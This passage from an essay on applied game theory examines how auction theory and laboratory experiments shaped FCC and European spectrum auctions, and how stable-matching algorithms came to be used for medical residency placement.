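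*Packages or single licences.* Letting firms make all-or-nothing bids for a pair of licences removes the exposure problem, because the firm that values the pair at 10 can't end up with only one of them. But package bids create a new difficulty, known as the threshold problem. Suppose this firm bids 9 for the pair, and two local firms each want one licence, which they value at 4 and 7. Together they could outbid the package, but each would like the other to pay more of the total. If they bid 3 and 5 and each waits for the other to go higher, the package wins, even though the local firms' combined value is higher.

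The number of possible packages also grows quickly with the number of licences. The first big sale of mobile phone licences offered 99, which bidders could have combined in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. The better design depended on how much more the licences were worth together than separately, which nobody knew. The FCC ruled out package bids because it feared the complexity and the threshold problem, although package bids had serious support among economists.

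Later experiments suggest that this choice had a drawback. At Congress's request, researchers compared the FCC's auction with a package auction designed by a consulting firm. Banks and colleagues found that the package auction performed better when licences were worth more together, but took much longer. They also found that several of the FCC's rules reduced efficiency. The experiments don't show what would have happened in 1994, when bidders had never tried package bidding on this scale and software had never handled it.

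### Plott's laboratory

Theorists had models of single features of an auction, but no model of a whole auction. The philosophers of science Alexandrova and Northcott argue in *Progress in Economics*, their study of the case, that laboratory experiments filled much of this gap. Plott worked on the auctions from autumn 1993 to autumn 1994. In his experiments, each subject received a slip of paper stating what a licence was worth to them. The experimenters therefore knew every valuation and could check whether the licence went to the person who valued it most, which is impossible in a real auction.

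Subjects behaved unexpectedly in one kind of auction, in which the price rises continuously and bidders drop out until only one is left. Someone who values the item at 50 should leave at 50, but subjects tended to stay in to make a competitor pay more, and risked winning something they did not want. These price bubbles were larger when subjects could see that rivals were still bidding. Plott found no theoretical basis for the difference, since people could have stayed in just because they expected others to. Hiding the information reduced the bubbles, but only if it stayed hidden. If all the bidders sat in one room, the click of a key or the blink of a screen could reveal that somebody had dropped out.

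A modeller could add spite to the payoffs, which is how Myerson would treat any missing factor, but only after somebody had observed it.

The experiments also showed that the effect of one rule depended on the other rules and on details of the software, in ways that theory usually could not predict. For example, an activity rule stops firms from waiting, but it may also force them to bid before they have learned anything from other firms' bids. Plott's team therefore tested whole packages of rules and software, and retested them after every significant change.

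In the first stage of testing, Caltech undergraduates took part in auctions using the FCC's actual software. The researchers then hired the same students to sabotage the system with moves such as withdrawing from the bidding and coming back, and paid them to keep diaries of what they tried. Finally, the researchers used a separate program to repeat every calculation from these auctions and find errors in the FCC's code.

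Plott then joined the committee that advised the FCC during the first auction. His team knew from experiments that the time between rounds made little difference to efficiency, so the committee could safely change it. *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott 1997) lists helping to manage the auction among the uses of the experiments, along with testing broad rules and developing the software.

By the time of the later experiments, the FCC had already decided on open bidding and ruled out package bids. Alexandrova and Northcott accept that the experiments justified some of these decisions only in retrospect. Plott's evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that the experiments made the design work than for the claim that they determined the design.

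### $20 billion

The first auction sold ten national paging licences in five days for $617 million. Bidding for the 99 mobile phone licences began in December 1994 and lasted more than three months. By July 1996 the FCC's auctions had raised about $20 billion, though some of the small firms that had bought on credit later failed to pay. For comparison, *Auctioning the Airwaves* quotes official forecasts of $1.3 billion to $5.7 billion from the Congressional Budget Office and $12.6 billion from the White House budget office.

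These figures show that the licences were worth more than officials had thought, but not how much of the money came from the design, because a simpler auction would also have raised billions. A lottery raises almost nothing, so most of the improvement over the old system probably came from holding an auction at all. A badly designed auction can still fail, as New Zealand had learned a few years earlier. But without a second sale of the same licences under simpler rules, nobody can measure what the simultaneous design added.

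High revenue does not prove efficiency either, because a monopolist can increase revenue by selling too little. Economists have therefore relied on indirect signs of efficiency. Similar licences sold for similar prices, unlike RCA's transponders. In the second paging auction, the FCC sold thirty licences, one per region in each of six frequency bands across five regions. Bidders assembled national sets in four of the six bands, and the one unusual price followed a failed attempt to manipulate the auction. Winners also resold few licences in the years that followed, which suggests that they still valued what they had bought.

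The resale evidence is weaker than it looks. McAfee and colleagues themselves point out that trading licences is slow and costly, and that ownership of the older cellular licences was still fragmented twelve years later. If trading is that difficult, licences may stay with the wrong firms. Similar prices are stronger evidence, but firms that tacitly divide the licences among themselves may also pay similar prices.

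The experimenters assessed efficiency another way. They ran laboratory auctions that resembled the real one as closely as possible and recorded how prices moved. The real prices followed a similar path, and since the laboratory prices were efficient, they argued that the real ones probably were too. But the laboratory valuations were partly guesses about the companies' own valuations, and an inefficient auction might produce a similar path.

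Fox and Bajari (2013), in *Measuring the Efficiency of an FCC Spectrum Auction*, tried to infer how firms valued licences from the results of one mobile phone auction, held in 1995–96. They assumed that no two winners could have raised their combined valuations by swapping a pair of licences. If one firm won Chicago and another won Atlanta, for instance, the two firms together must have valued that outcome at least as much as the reverse. They used thousands of such comparisons to estimate roughly how much firms valued having neighbouring licences, and concluded that dividing the country into four large regions would have produced a better result. If they are right, the auction's main weakness was how the FCC had drawn the licence areas before the bidding started. But their assumption rules out any inefficiency that such a swap could have fixed, and they justify it partly with models of how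 firms bid.

Congress had also wanted licences to go to small businesses and to firms owned by women or members of minority groups. In the first paging auction the FCC gave such firms a 25 per cent discount on their bids, and they won nothing. In the second it raised the discount to 40 per cent, and they won every licence that carried it. This formally met the requirement, but the firms kept little of the benefit, because even after the discount they paid only slightly less than other firms paid for similar licences. For example, a firm that bid 160 would pay 96 after the discount, while a similar licence without one might sell for 100. McAfee and colleagues think that some of these firms may have been created to collect the discount.

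### Who gets the credit?

Game theorists were quick to claim the auctions as a success for their field. In *Analyzing the Airwaves Auction*, McAfee and McMillan (1996) quoted a magazine's description of the auctions as the "most dramatic example of game theory's new power". They wrote that the FCC had chosen a novel design over tested ones because theorists predicted it would lead to more competitive bidding and a better match between licences and firms. McMillan later told Buell (2000) that the auctions were a rare case of public policy "flowing directly from academic research".

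Others describe a less direct route from theory to the auction. In *Sophisticated Economics for Complex Regulatory Reform*, Brock judges that the auction theory of the time could not determine the format. In his Nobel lecture, Milgrom (2024) says that he and Wilson designed the auction in a few months, and that this inspired him to study its properties. Most earlier theory had dealt with existing rules and the sale of a single item, so the full theory of the FCC's auction came after the auction.

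The theorists' contribution was still significant. Milgrom and Wilson had no solved model of the auction, but the activity rule came from asking what a self-interested bidder would do if the rules allowed it to wait, the kind of question game theorists are trained to ask. The rule also changed the decision. Most of the economists had initially favoured a sequential sale, and the simultaneous design would have been hard to defend without an answer to the waiting problem. By the standards used earlier for military cases, this is good evidence that the FCC would have decided differently without the theorists. Nobody has shown a comparable effect for RAND's duels.

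Experimenters respond that some costly lessons could have been learned in the laboratory. Giberson's *FCC Auction Design* summarises a later assessment by David Porter and Vernon Smith, who noted that bidding tactics that surprised the FCC had appeared many times in experiments. Morett's *How To Build An Auction Machine* (2019) credits the theorists with a blueprint and the experimenters with the data missing from it. When Milgrom and Wilson won the 2020 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) said that their insights had directly shaped real markets, but called the invention of new auction formats a collective effort.

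Alexandrova and Northcott report that the historian of economics Edward Nik-Khah disputes this whole account and argues that telecom companies shaped the auction design in their own interests. Because theory did not single out one best design, each company could hire a theorist to present the rules it preferred as the efficient ones. He also argues that the auctions succeeded only in raising money, and failed to spread ownership or bring wireless services to rural areas.

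McAfee and colleagues reply that academics were generally unwilling to defend a client's aims when they conflicted with the public interest. McAfee had worked for one of the bidders and McMillan for the FCC, so they are not neutral. They concede that some lobbying was obvious. MCI, the only large telephone company without spectrum, campaigned for a single national licence, which the ownership limits would have made hard for rivals with existing licences to buy.

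Nik-Khah is surely right that companies paid for much of the advice and that gaps in the theory gave them room to argue. It is harder to show that the final rules served a particular company. MCI did not get its national licence, and the proposals for a sequential sale lost support partly because each company wanted a different order. This disagreement helped the simultaneous design, which did not require anyone to choose an order.

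### Models as open formulas

Alexandrova and Northcott use the case to examine what a designer can learn from an auction model. In the models, open auctions defeat the winner's curse when perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets compete for a single item. The FCC's bidders were inexperienced, very probably had limited budgets, and were competing for many licences at once. The designers knew that this made two of the five assumptions behind game models plainly doubtful, namely that payoffs are known and that players behave as modelled.

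One response to false assumptions is to replace each with a realistic one and check whether the result still holds. Nobody could do that for the FCC's auction because the mathematics was too hard. Another response is to treat the result as a stable tendency, so that an open auction always pushes against the winner's curse even when other forces are at work. But the experiments had shown that a rule's effect could change when other rules changed. Plott took no position on whether open bidding would overcome the curse when licences were worth more together.

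Alexandrova and Northcott conclude that the models worked as "open formulas". An open formula has the form "in situation *x*, feature *F* causes behaviour *B*", with *x* left blank. It does not yet make a claim about the world. Designers turn it into one in three steps:

1. They take a cause and an effect from the model, such as open bidding and bids that are not held down by fear of the curse.
2. They fill in the blank with conditions they can arrange, such as a particular activity rule, set of increments and piece of software. These need not be the conditions in the model.
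3. They build those conditions and test whether the cause has the effect.

A successful test supports the completed claim about that particular set of rules and software, but in Alexandrova and Northcott's view it does not support the model, because the model did not imply that the claim would hold under those conditions. They compare auction designers to racing teams. All the teams know the same physics, and the winners are usually those that spend the most time in the wind tunnel.

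This account fits the history better than the claim that the policy came directly from research, and it explains why designers could sensibly use models they knew to be false. But Alexandrova and Northcott go too far when they deny the models any support. They accept that the auction would have been impossible without modern auction theory. Ten design choices with two options each allow 1,024 auctions, and Plott's students could test only a few. The theorists' suggestions led to a working design within months, which would be surprising if the models behind them were no better than guesses. That is some evidence that the models describe real incentives, though it doesn't show that any of their predictions will hold in the next auction without further testing.

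## What happened when auction theory was applied again?

Governments have sold radio licences many times since 1994, usually with economists' help, and the results have ranged from record revenues to a parliamentary inquiry. New Zealand and Australia held sales before the FCC did, and those sales embarrassed both governments.

### Two early sales

New Zealand created property rights in the airwaves in 1989 and at first sold them by tender, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*. The highest bidder won but paid only the amount of the second-highest bid. For a single licence this rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no bidder can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose a firm values a licence at 10. Bidding 8 doesn't lower the price the firm pays if it wins, and the firm loses the licence if a rival bids 9. Bidding 12 changes the result only if the highest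 rival bid is between 10 and 12, and then the firm wins but pays more than the licence is worth to it.

The second-price rule encourages honest bids, but it doesn't ensure that the second-highest bid is high. McAfee lists one winner who bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another who bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. In an often-repeated story, a student bid NZ$1 for a small city's television licence, was the only bidder and paid nothing. The government lost less than the difference between these bids and the prices paid, because a firm that had to pay its own bid would have offered less than NZ$7 million. But with a reserve price (a minimum) of NZ$1 million, the government would have collected that much from the same firm.

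New Zealand also sold seven similar television licences at once, with separate sealed bids for each. The Totalisator Agency Board bid NZ$401,000 on each of six licences and won one, for NZ$100,000. The winners of the other five each paid the Board's bid of NZ$401,000. The Board hadn't bid on the seventh licence, which went to a firm that had offered only about NZ$255,000. McAfee thinks the allocation was probably inefficient. In an open auction, the Board could have seen the low price and switched.

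Australia sold two satellite television licences in 1993. The Independent reported that two little-known companies, Hi Vision and Ucom, bid A$212 million and A$177 million when people had expected bids of A$60 million to A$90 million. The government had waived its usual 5 per cent deposit and charged a fee instead, which The Independent put at A$500. Neither company could pay. The government then brought back the deposit for later bidders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite TV Bid Thrown Out* (1993).

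McAfee adds that firms each entered many bids and withdrew the high ones, until the licences sold for A$117 million and A$77 million. If withdrawing is free, a firm can bid 100, 150 and 200, find out that its best rival offered 90, and keep only the bid of 100. A 5 per cent deposit keeps out bidders with no money, but it wouldn't stop this, because a firm gains by forfeiting A$10.6 million to cut its price from A$212 million to A$117 million. The FCC's rule that a bidder who withdraws must make up any shortfall removes the whole saving.

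### Thirteen bidders in Britain, four in Switzerland

In 2000 and 2001, European governments auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones. The licences were similar but sold for quite different prices. The figures below come from Paul Klemperer's *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (2001) and *Using and Abusing Economic Theory* (2002). Klemperer was the principal auction theorist advising the British government.

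| Sale | Licences | Bidders | Revenue per head, euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, March–April 2000 | 5 | 13 | 650 |
| Netherlands, July 2000 | 5 | 6 | 170 |
| Germany, July–August 2000 | 4 to 6 | 7 | 615 |
| Italy, October 2000 | 5 | 6 | 240 |
| Austria, November 2000 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 100 |
| Switzerland, November–December 2000 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Denmark, September 2001 | 4 | 5 | 95 |

Britain had four established phone companies and at first expected to sell four licences. Its advisers worried that nobody else would bid. They planned an "Anglo-Dutch" auction, with open bidding until five firms remained and then sealed bids for the four licences, to give a newcomer who reached the last five a real chance. Once the government could offer a fifth licence, at least one had to go to a newcomer, so it switched to an ordinary open auction. Nine newcomers entered, and the sale raised 39 billion euros.

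Switzerland copied the British auction without the spare licence. Nine firms planned to bid, but some dropped out and others formed joint ventures, which the government allowed. In the week before the auction was due to begin, the number of bidders fell to four, the same as the number of licences. The government postponed the sale and tried to change the rules, but the bidders successfully argued that it had to keep the original ones. The four firms paid little more than the reserve price, which per head was about a thirtieth of what Britain had received.

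Falling confidence in 3G explains part of the difference. European telecom shares lost over a third of their value between the two auctions. But in the week before the Swiss sale was due to start, analysts still expected it to raise 400 to 600 euros per head. Shares in Swisscom, one of the winners, jumped when the number of bidders fell to four, which suggests investors thought it had got a bargain.

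### What mattered more than the theorems

The best-known result in advanced auction theory is probably Milgrom and Weber's, which the FCC's advisers used to argue for open bidding. To show how much the result affects revenue, Klemperer cites calculations in which bidders' profits are about 20 per cent higher in a sealed auction than in an open one when their valuations have a correlation of 0.5. If firms value a licence at 700 euros per head and an open auction brings in 650, their profit is 50. A sealed auction would raise that profit to 60 and bring in 640. The actual sales brought in between 20 and 650 euros per head.

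Klemperer argues that designers should worry mainly about attracting bidders and preventing collusion. In an open auction, a strong firm can always outbid a weak one. The weak firm knows this and may not spend money preparing a bid, so the strong firm can win cheaply. In a sealed-bid auction, the strong firm may offer too little and lose. The FCC's advisers had counted this risk against sealed bids, but it also gives a weaker firm a reason to take part, because it might win.

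The Dutch sale is good evidence for this view because Klemperer and another economist, Emiel Maasland, had predicted its failure. The Netherlands had five licences and five established companies, and it chose an open auction anyway. Potential newcomers partnered with the established firms. Versatel, the only outsider to bid, stopped after a rival threatened to sue it for continuing. The government had forecast almost 10 billion euros but received less than 3 billion, and parliament opened an inquiry.

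Denmark had the same problem a year later, with four licences and four established companies. The auction's designers had read Klemperer's work and chose sealed bids, with every winner paying the fourth-highest bid. A newcomer won a licence, and revenue was almost double what most people had expected. Klemperer's theoretical argument clearly influenced the decision and probably improved the result.

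Hong Kong's designers had read the same work. They wanted the four winners to pay the fourth-highest bid but didn't want the public to see that three firms would have paid more. So they proposed raising the price in secret until only three firms remained, and charging the four winners the last price that four had accepted. The strongest companies lobbied for a "small change", stopping when four firms remained. Under the original rule, a strong firm that stayed in to keep out a newcomer risked raising its own price. The change meant that a losing firm's bid set the price, so a strong firm could safely outlast any newcomer. Only four firms entered, and they paid the reserve price.

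The Swiss government's advisers recommended a high reserve price along with the open auction. Politicians dislike high reserves because an unsold licence looks like a failure, so Switzerland ran the auction without this safeguard. Klemperer thinks designers should foresee such pressure, as doctors allow for patients who don't finish their pills.

Most auction models take the number of bidders as given, so they leave out some important moves, such as staying out of the auction or forming a partnership with a rival. This omission fits the argument built from Taleb's work, because it made an accurate theorem a poor guide. But economists had identified the danger in advance, whereas the casino's tiger attack was a surprise. Klemperer describes their reasoning as undergraduate economics. It is also elementary game theory, since it involves predicting what a weak firm will do if it expects a strong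 one to outbid it.

Klemperer is defending an auction he helped design, and he concedes that Britain had an advantage in going first, before firms had learned which of them were strongest. The German auction also shows that high revenue doesn't prove good design. The two biggest bidders could have pushed up the price until a weaker firm left, or settled early for smaller licences. Deutsche Telekom kept the price rising, then gave up just as the price approached the level at which weaker firms had quit in Britain. It therefore paid far more without removing a competitor. Austria copied the German rules three months later and raised a sixth as much per head.

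### Messages in the digits

In an open auction for many licences, firms can negotiate through their bids. In an American sale in 1996–97, US West and a smaller company, McLeod, were competing for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars, but US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences that it had shown no interest in and that McLeod had seemed sure to win. McLeod understood the threat and dropped out of Rochester. It then outbid US West in Iowa, so the threat cost US West nothing.

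Mannesmann sent an even simpler message with its opening bids in Germany's 1999 sale of ten blocks of spectrum. It bid 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Each new bid had to be at least 10 per cent higher than the last, and 18.18 million plus 10 per cent is about 20 million. T-Mobil, its only serious rival, took this as an offer to split the blocks equally at 20 million, bid that amount on the first five, and left the others alone. The auction ended after two rounds.

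Economists had known that open bidding makes collusion easier, but they hadn't identified the last digits of a bid as a way to collude. Laboratory testing had been very useful to the FCC, but it didn't help here. One bidder's advisers had run an experiment that copied the German auction's rules, and their subjects, who were less sophisticated than the real bidders, competed hard for all ten blocks. Klemperer points out that elementary theory predicted the outcome better, because the firms had an obvious way to share the blocks and could see and punish cheating at once.

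The FCC later made firms choose from a list of amounts instead of typing their own, and hid bidders' identities during the auction. Denmark went further because firms might secretly agree to watch each other submit sealed bids. It let each firm submit several bids at different places and counted only the highest, so no firm could be sure that its partner hadn't submitted another bid elsewhere. It also arranged for phoney bids to hide how many firms were competing.

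### Winning on credit

The FCC created a different problem when it reserved a set of mobile phone licences, the C block, for small firms and let them put down 10 per cent of their bids and pay the rest over ten years. Suppose a licence is equally likely to turn out to be worth 150 or 30, an average of 90. A firm that pays 100 in cash expects to lose 10. A firm that puts down 10 and owes 90 makes 50 if the licence is worth 150. If the licence is worth 30, the firm defaults and loses only the deposit. On average it makes 20, and it could bid up to 136 before it expected to lose money. The auction therefore rewarded the firms most willing to gamble.

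Winning bids in the C block came to $13.4 billion in May 1996. *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions* (Bulow, Levin and Milgrom, 2009) lists the price as $1.77 per megahertz per person covered, compared with 36 cents for three other blocks eight months later. The sales differed in more than credit, but some C block winners had clearly bid more than they could pay. The largest, NextWave, filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC resold NextWave's licences in 2001 but had to undo their sale. The Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that the agency couldn't cancel the licences just because a bankrupt company had failed to pay. The auction's designers had planned for firms withdrawing bids, but hadn't planned for a winner keeping its licences through bankruptcy.

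The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026) sets out much stricter rules. Winners must pay 20 per cent within ten business days of the official notice and the rest two weeks later, and receive no licence until they have paid in full. A firm that defaults owes any shortfall when the licence sells again, plus 20 per cent of its own bid or the new one, whichever is lower. If it bid 100 and the licence later sells for 60, it owes 52, made up of the shortfall of 40 and a further 12, which is 20 per cent of 60.

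### Advice to a bidder

Theorists also advise the firms that bid. In 2006 the FCC offered 1,122 licences in an auction that raised $13.9 billion. A group of cable television companies, bidding as SpectrumCo, wanted to build a national mobile network, and so did a group of satellite television companies. Neither could use a network with no coverage in New York or Los Angeles, so both risked paying for part of a set of licences they couldn't complete, which is known as the exposure problem. Bulow and colleagues, who advised SpectrumCo, describe how it dealt with this risk.

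Their model shows why the order in which prices settle matters. Suppose a firm values two licences, A and B, at 10 together and either one alone at nothing. The price of A is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and that of B anywhere from 0 to 6. If B sells first, the firm should bid up to 5 for it, because A will then cost 5 on average. Its expected profit is about 2.08. If A sells first, the firm should bid up to 7 for it, and its expected profit rises to 2.45. The firm does better when the licence with the more uncertain price sells first, because it can drop out if that price is too high without having already bought the other licence.

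In the real auction, prices for the large regional licences were rising together, although the coastal ones would certainly end up costing more. SpectrumCo could have ended up with the licences for the middle of the country before it knew the price of New York. On a Monday morning, it doubled the prices of the Northeast and West licences in a single round to resolve that uncertainty and put pressure on the group of satellite companies. The group had two hours to respond. It used a waiver and then left the auction.

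SpectrumCo based its next move on a forecast of the auction's final revenue. Its advisers had noticed that large companies usually come to an auction with a fixed budget. As prices rise, each company bids on fewer licences but keeps offering about the same total. If every bidder does this, the sum of all bids, including losing ones, soon approaches the final revenue. By Monday evening, that sum had peaked at $14.2 billion. Most of the bidding was on the large licences, and the smaller ones, which covered more than half of the spectrum, looked likely to sell cheaply. SpectrumCo switched to the smaller licences on Tuesday.

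SpectrumCo bought licences covering 91 per cent of the population for just under $2.4 billion, or 45 cents per megahertz per person. The other four largest buyers paid 68 cents on average. Bulow and colleagues calculate that SpectrumCo saved more than $1.1 billion compared with that price, though they say luck surely helped.

SpectrumCo did get a discount, but it's hard to say how much of it came from the advice. MetroPCS, one of the other buyers, bought licences in dense cities, which usually cost more. Another set of small licences sold for 42 cents on average, less than SpectrumCo paid, so the bargain was available to any firm that looked for it. The advisers' account is good evidence that their analysis changed what SpectrumCo did, but the advisers also have the most to gain from a large estimate of the saving.

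Much of the analysis wasn't strictly game theory either. The forecast came from a pattern in earlier auctions, and the model of A and B assumes rivals bid mechanically up to a fixed price, so both are closer to decision theory by O'Neill's test. The forecast also failed badly in 2008, when the sum of bids peaked at $25.6 billion but the auction raised only $19.6 billion. A budget forecast works only if bidders want to spend their budgets, and Google had bid $4.7 billion for a set of licences mainly to trigger a rule opening them to other companies' devices. It left as soon as Verizon outbid it.

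The FCC restricted jump bids after SpectrumCo's success. The cable companies never built their network, and in 2011 they agreed to sell the licences to Verizon for $3.6 billion. Expensive advice has helped other bidders less. Klemperer says that European bidders whose advisers were described as experts in auction theory followed strategies that cost them billions of euros.

### Buying channels from television stations

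By the 2010s, phone companies wanted spectrum that television stations held. In 2012 Congress let the FCC buy spectrum from the stations and sell it to phone companies, using the phone companies' bids to pay the stations. Milgrom led the team that designed this "incentive auction," which ran from March 2016 to March 2017.

1. The FCC set a target for how much spectrum to clear.
2. It offered each station a high price to give up its channel, then lowered the offers round by round. A station could refuse and stay on the air, as long as the FCC could still find it a channel in the smaller television band. When no channel was left for a station, its price froze, and the FCC bought it out at that price.
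3. Phone companies bid for the cleared spectrum in an ascending auction.
4. If their bids covered the cost, the sale could close. Otherwise the FCC lowered the target and repeated both auctions.

Suppose a city has three stations, worth 10, 20 and 30 to their owners, and room for only one after the sale. When the offers fall to 30, the owner of the most valuable station refuses and takes the remaining channel. The offers to the other two freeze at 30, so the FCC pays 60 in total. If each station has a different owner, none of them can do better by leaving earlier or later, so the rules are strategy-proof. In a real auction, nearby stations interfere with each other, and checking whether about 3,000 of them could still fit required new software.

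The guarantee fails if one company owns several stations. Suppose it owns the stations worth 10 and 20. It can withdraw the one worth 20 when the offers are still at 50, which freezes the prices of the other two at that level. It then receives 50 and keeps a station worth 20, a total of 70 instead of 60. The FCC pays 100 and buys out a more valuable station in place of the one withdrawn. This was a practical concern, because investment firms had bought dozens of stations before the auction.

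The FCC needed four attempts to match what buyers would pay with what sellers would accept. *Spectrum Auctions* (Myers, 2023) gives the cost and revenue for each amount of spectrum.

| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Cost of buying out stations | Phone companies' bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| Second | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| Third | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
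| Fourth | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.8 billion |

The auction raised $19.8 billion. About $10 billion went to 175 stations and more than $7 billion to the Treasury. Between the third and fourth stages, the amount of spectrum fell by 22 per cent and the cost of buying it fell by three quarters, while the phone companies' bids hardly changed. If officials had had to choose one amount in advance, they could easily have picked 108 megahertz and been unable to pay for it. Nobody has tried a simpler version, but the FCC probably needed theorists to arrive at this design and computer scientists to run it.

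### The auctions of 2026

The FCC's authority to hold auctions lapsed in 2023. Neenan (2026) explains in *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion* that Congress first authorised a single sale, then restored the general authority and ordered the FCC to sell at least 800 megahertz by 2034. The single sale, Auction 113, ran for 72 rounds in June 2026. Seventeen firms qualified to bid, and seven together won all 200 licences for $3.57 billion.

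The FCC (2026) called the auction "highly successful" and said that proceeds had exceeded expectations, but it was judging its own sale. Telecompetitor's *FCC Announces Winners of Its Recent Spectrum Auction* reports that Verizon paid $3.16 billion, 89 per cent of the total. T-Mobile won more licences, 102 to Verizon's 82, but paid only $278 million. Verizon's large share doesn't by itself indicate a fault, since licences differ greatly in value, but ten of the seventeen qualified bidders won no licences.

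The rules clearly got winning bidders to pay, which earlier rules had failed to do. All 200 licences were left over from an auction in 2014, when bidders had withdrawn or defaulted. The spectrum had been idle for more than eleven years, partly because bidders had failed to pay and partly because Congress had let the auctions stop. The FCC issued 199 of the licences in August, according to its *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau Grants Auction 113 Licenses* (2026). It must hold its next big sale, of frequencies in the upper C-band, by July 2027.

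## Has the theory of matching worked for doctors, schools and kidney patients?

Auctions give licences to the firms that pay most for them. Hospitals don't sell training posts to new doctors, public schools don't sell places, and US law forbids the sale of kidneys. Economists have designed rules for these cases too, using matching theory, the part of game theory that studies who ends up with whom. A matching of doctors and hospitals is stable if nobody would rather have no partner than the one they were given, and no doctor and hospital could both do better by ignoring the result and making their own arrangement.

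In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962), the mathematicians Gale and Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists if each doctor wants one post and each side can rank the other. Their proof is a procedure, deferred acceptance, that finds a stable matching.

### Three doctors and three hospitals

The economist Alvin Roth gives a small example with men and women in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (2007). The lists below use doctors and hospitals instead, with one post at each hospital.

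| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Lakeside | City | Hill |
| Bob | City | Lakeside | Hill |
| Cal | City | Lakeside | Hill |
| City | Ann | Bob | Cal |
| Lakeside | Cal | Ann | Bob |
| Hill | Ann | Bob | Cal |

Doctors apply to hospitals in order of preference. Each hospital holds the best application it has received so far, without accepting it, and rejects the rest.

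1. Ann applies to Lakeside, and Bob and Cal apply to City. City holds Bob and rejects Cal.
2. Cal applies to Lakeside, which prefers him to Ann and rejects her.
3. Ann applies to City, which prefers her to Bob and rejects him.
4. Bob applies to Lakeside, which keeps Cal.
5. Bob applies to Hill, which has no other applicant. Nobody is left to apply, so the hospitals accept the doctors they are holding.

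Ann goes to City, Bob to Hill and Cal to Lakeside. Bob would prefer either of the other hospitals, but both have turned him down for someone they rank higher. The result is stable whatever the lists contain, because any doctor who prefers another hospital has already applied there and lost the post to someone that hospital ranks higher.

A stable match can still rule out a swap that both people want. Ann and Cal would each get their first choice if they swapped, and Bob would still be at Hill. But City would then have Cal, whom it ranks below Bob, and Bob would rather be at City, so Bob and City would have a reason to break the arrangement.

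When doctors do the applying, the procedure is strategy-proof for them, so a doctor loses nothing by trying for a long shot first. Cal's failed application to City, for example, did not stop him from displacing Ann at Lakeside. Hospitals, however, can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. Suppose Dee prefers City to Hill and Eve prefers Hill to City, while City prefers Eve and Hill prefers Dee. With honest lists, both doctors get their first choice. If City instead claims that Dee is unacceptable, Dee applies to Hill, Hill drops Eve for her, and Eve applies to City, which then gets its first choice.

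If hospitals make the offers instead, the result favours hospitals, and doctors can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Roth proved in 1982 that no procedure that always produces a stable matching can be strategy-proof for everybody.

### A procedure older than its theory

In the first half of the twentieth century, US hospitals competed for new doctors by hiring them earlier and earlier. By 1945 they were signing up students almost two years before graduation. Medical schools then agreed to withhold information about students until a set date. That stopped the early hiring but created a conflict over how long students had to answer offers. A student who had an offer from one hospital and was on the waiting list at a better one wanted to delay, while the first hospital wanted an answer before its other candidates took jobs elsewhere. By 1949 even a 12-hour deadline seemed too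 long to hospitals.

In 1952 the medical associations introduced a national clearinghouse, now the National Resident Matching Program, which collects ranked lists from students and hospitals and matches them. The organisers' first plan was unstable and made it risky for students to list their true preferences. At the last minute they replaced it with a procedure adapted from a regional scheme in Boston. Roth showed in 1984 that this procedure gives the same result as deferred acceptance with hospitals making the offers. About 95 per cent of US medical graduates took part and accepted the result, although they were free to go elsewhere.

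The organisers had found a stable procedure ten years before Gale and Shapley published theirs, so its success is not evidence that game theory helped design it. Its success could still be evidence that the theory explains why some clearinghouses last.

### Seven British schemes

British hospitals had the same trouble in the 1960s. A Royal Commission pointed to the American clearinghouse, but the medical literature didn't explain in detail how it worked, so each region devised its own. In *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets*, Roth (1991) compared the seven for which he could get an exact description.

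| Scheme | Always stable? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, 1969 | Yes | Survived |
| Cardiff | Yes, apart from rare exceptions | Survived |
| Newcastle | No | Abandoned |
| Birmingham | No | Abandoned |
| Edinburgh, 1967 | No | Abandoned |
| London Hospital | No | Survived |
| Cambridge | No | Survived |

Newcastle's rule multiplied the rank a student gave a consultant (a senior doctor with posts to fill) by the rank the consultant gave the student, and made the matches with the lowest products first. If a consultant and a student rank each other third, their product is 9. But if the consultant's sixth choice ranks that consultant first, the product is only 6, so the computer makes that match instead. In Roth's example, the first student also ends up with a sixth choice, though this student and the consultant would much rather have had each other.

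They could have prevented this by agreeing beforehand to rank each other first, which gives a product of 1 and guarantees the match. Students and consultants soon worked this out, and shortly before Newcastle dropped its scheme in 1981, up to 80 per cent of them were listing only a first choice. Those who followed the rules often found that the good posts and candidates had gone. A stable procedure removes most of the reason for such private deals, because it leaves no student and consultant who would both gain from one.

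The two unstable schemes that survived used a different method, which gave points for high rankings and maximised the total. Both were small, and each served a single medical school. Organisers told Roth that they frowned on students who refused a post, which they called "pretty bad form". In a community where everyone knows each other, that disapproval may be enough to keep an unstable scheme running.

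Seven schemes is a small sample. If three of the seven had failed at random, there would still have been a two in seven chance that both stable ones survived. Edinburgh is stronger evidence than the overall count, because the same city replaced an unstable scheme with a stable one and kept it. But the regions differed in many ways, so the economists ran laboratory experiments, as the FCC's advisers had for auctions.

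In *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*, Kagel and Roth put six "firms" and six "workers" in each market. Half of each group were highly productive. A productive partner was worth about $15 and an unproductive one about $5. A firm could make one offer in each of three periods, and matching before the last period cost each partner $1 or $2. After ten rounds, they added a clearinghouse to the last period and ran another fifteen rounds. Three sessions used Newcastle's rule and three used deferred acceptance, with identical instructions.

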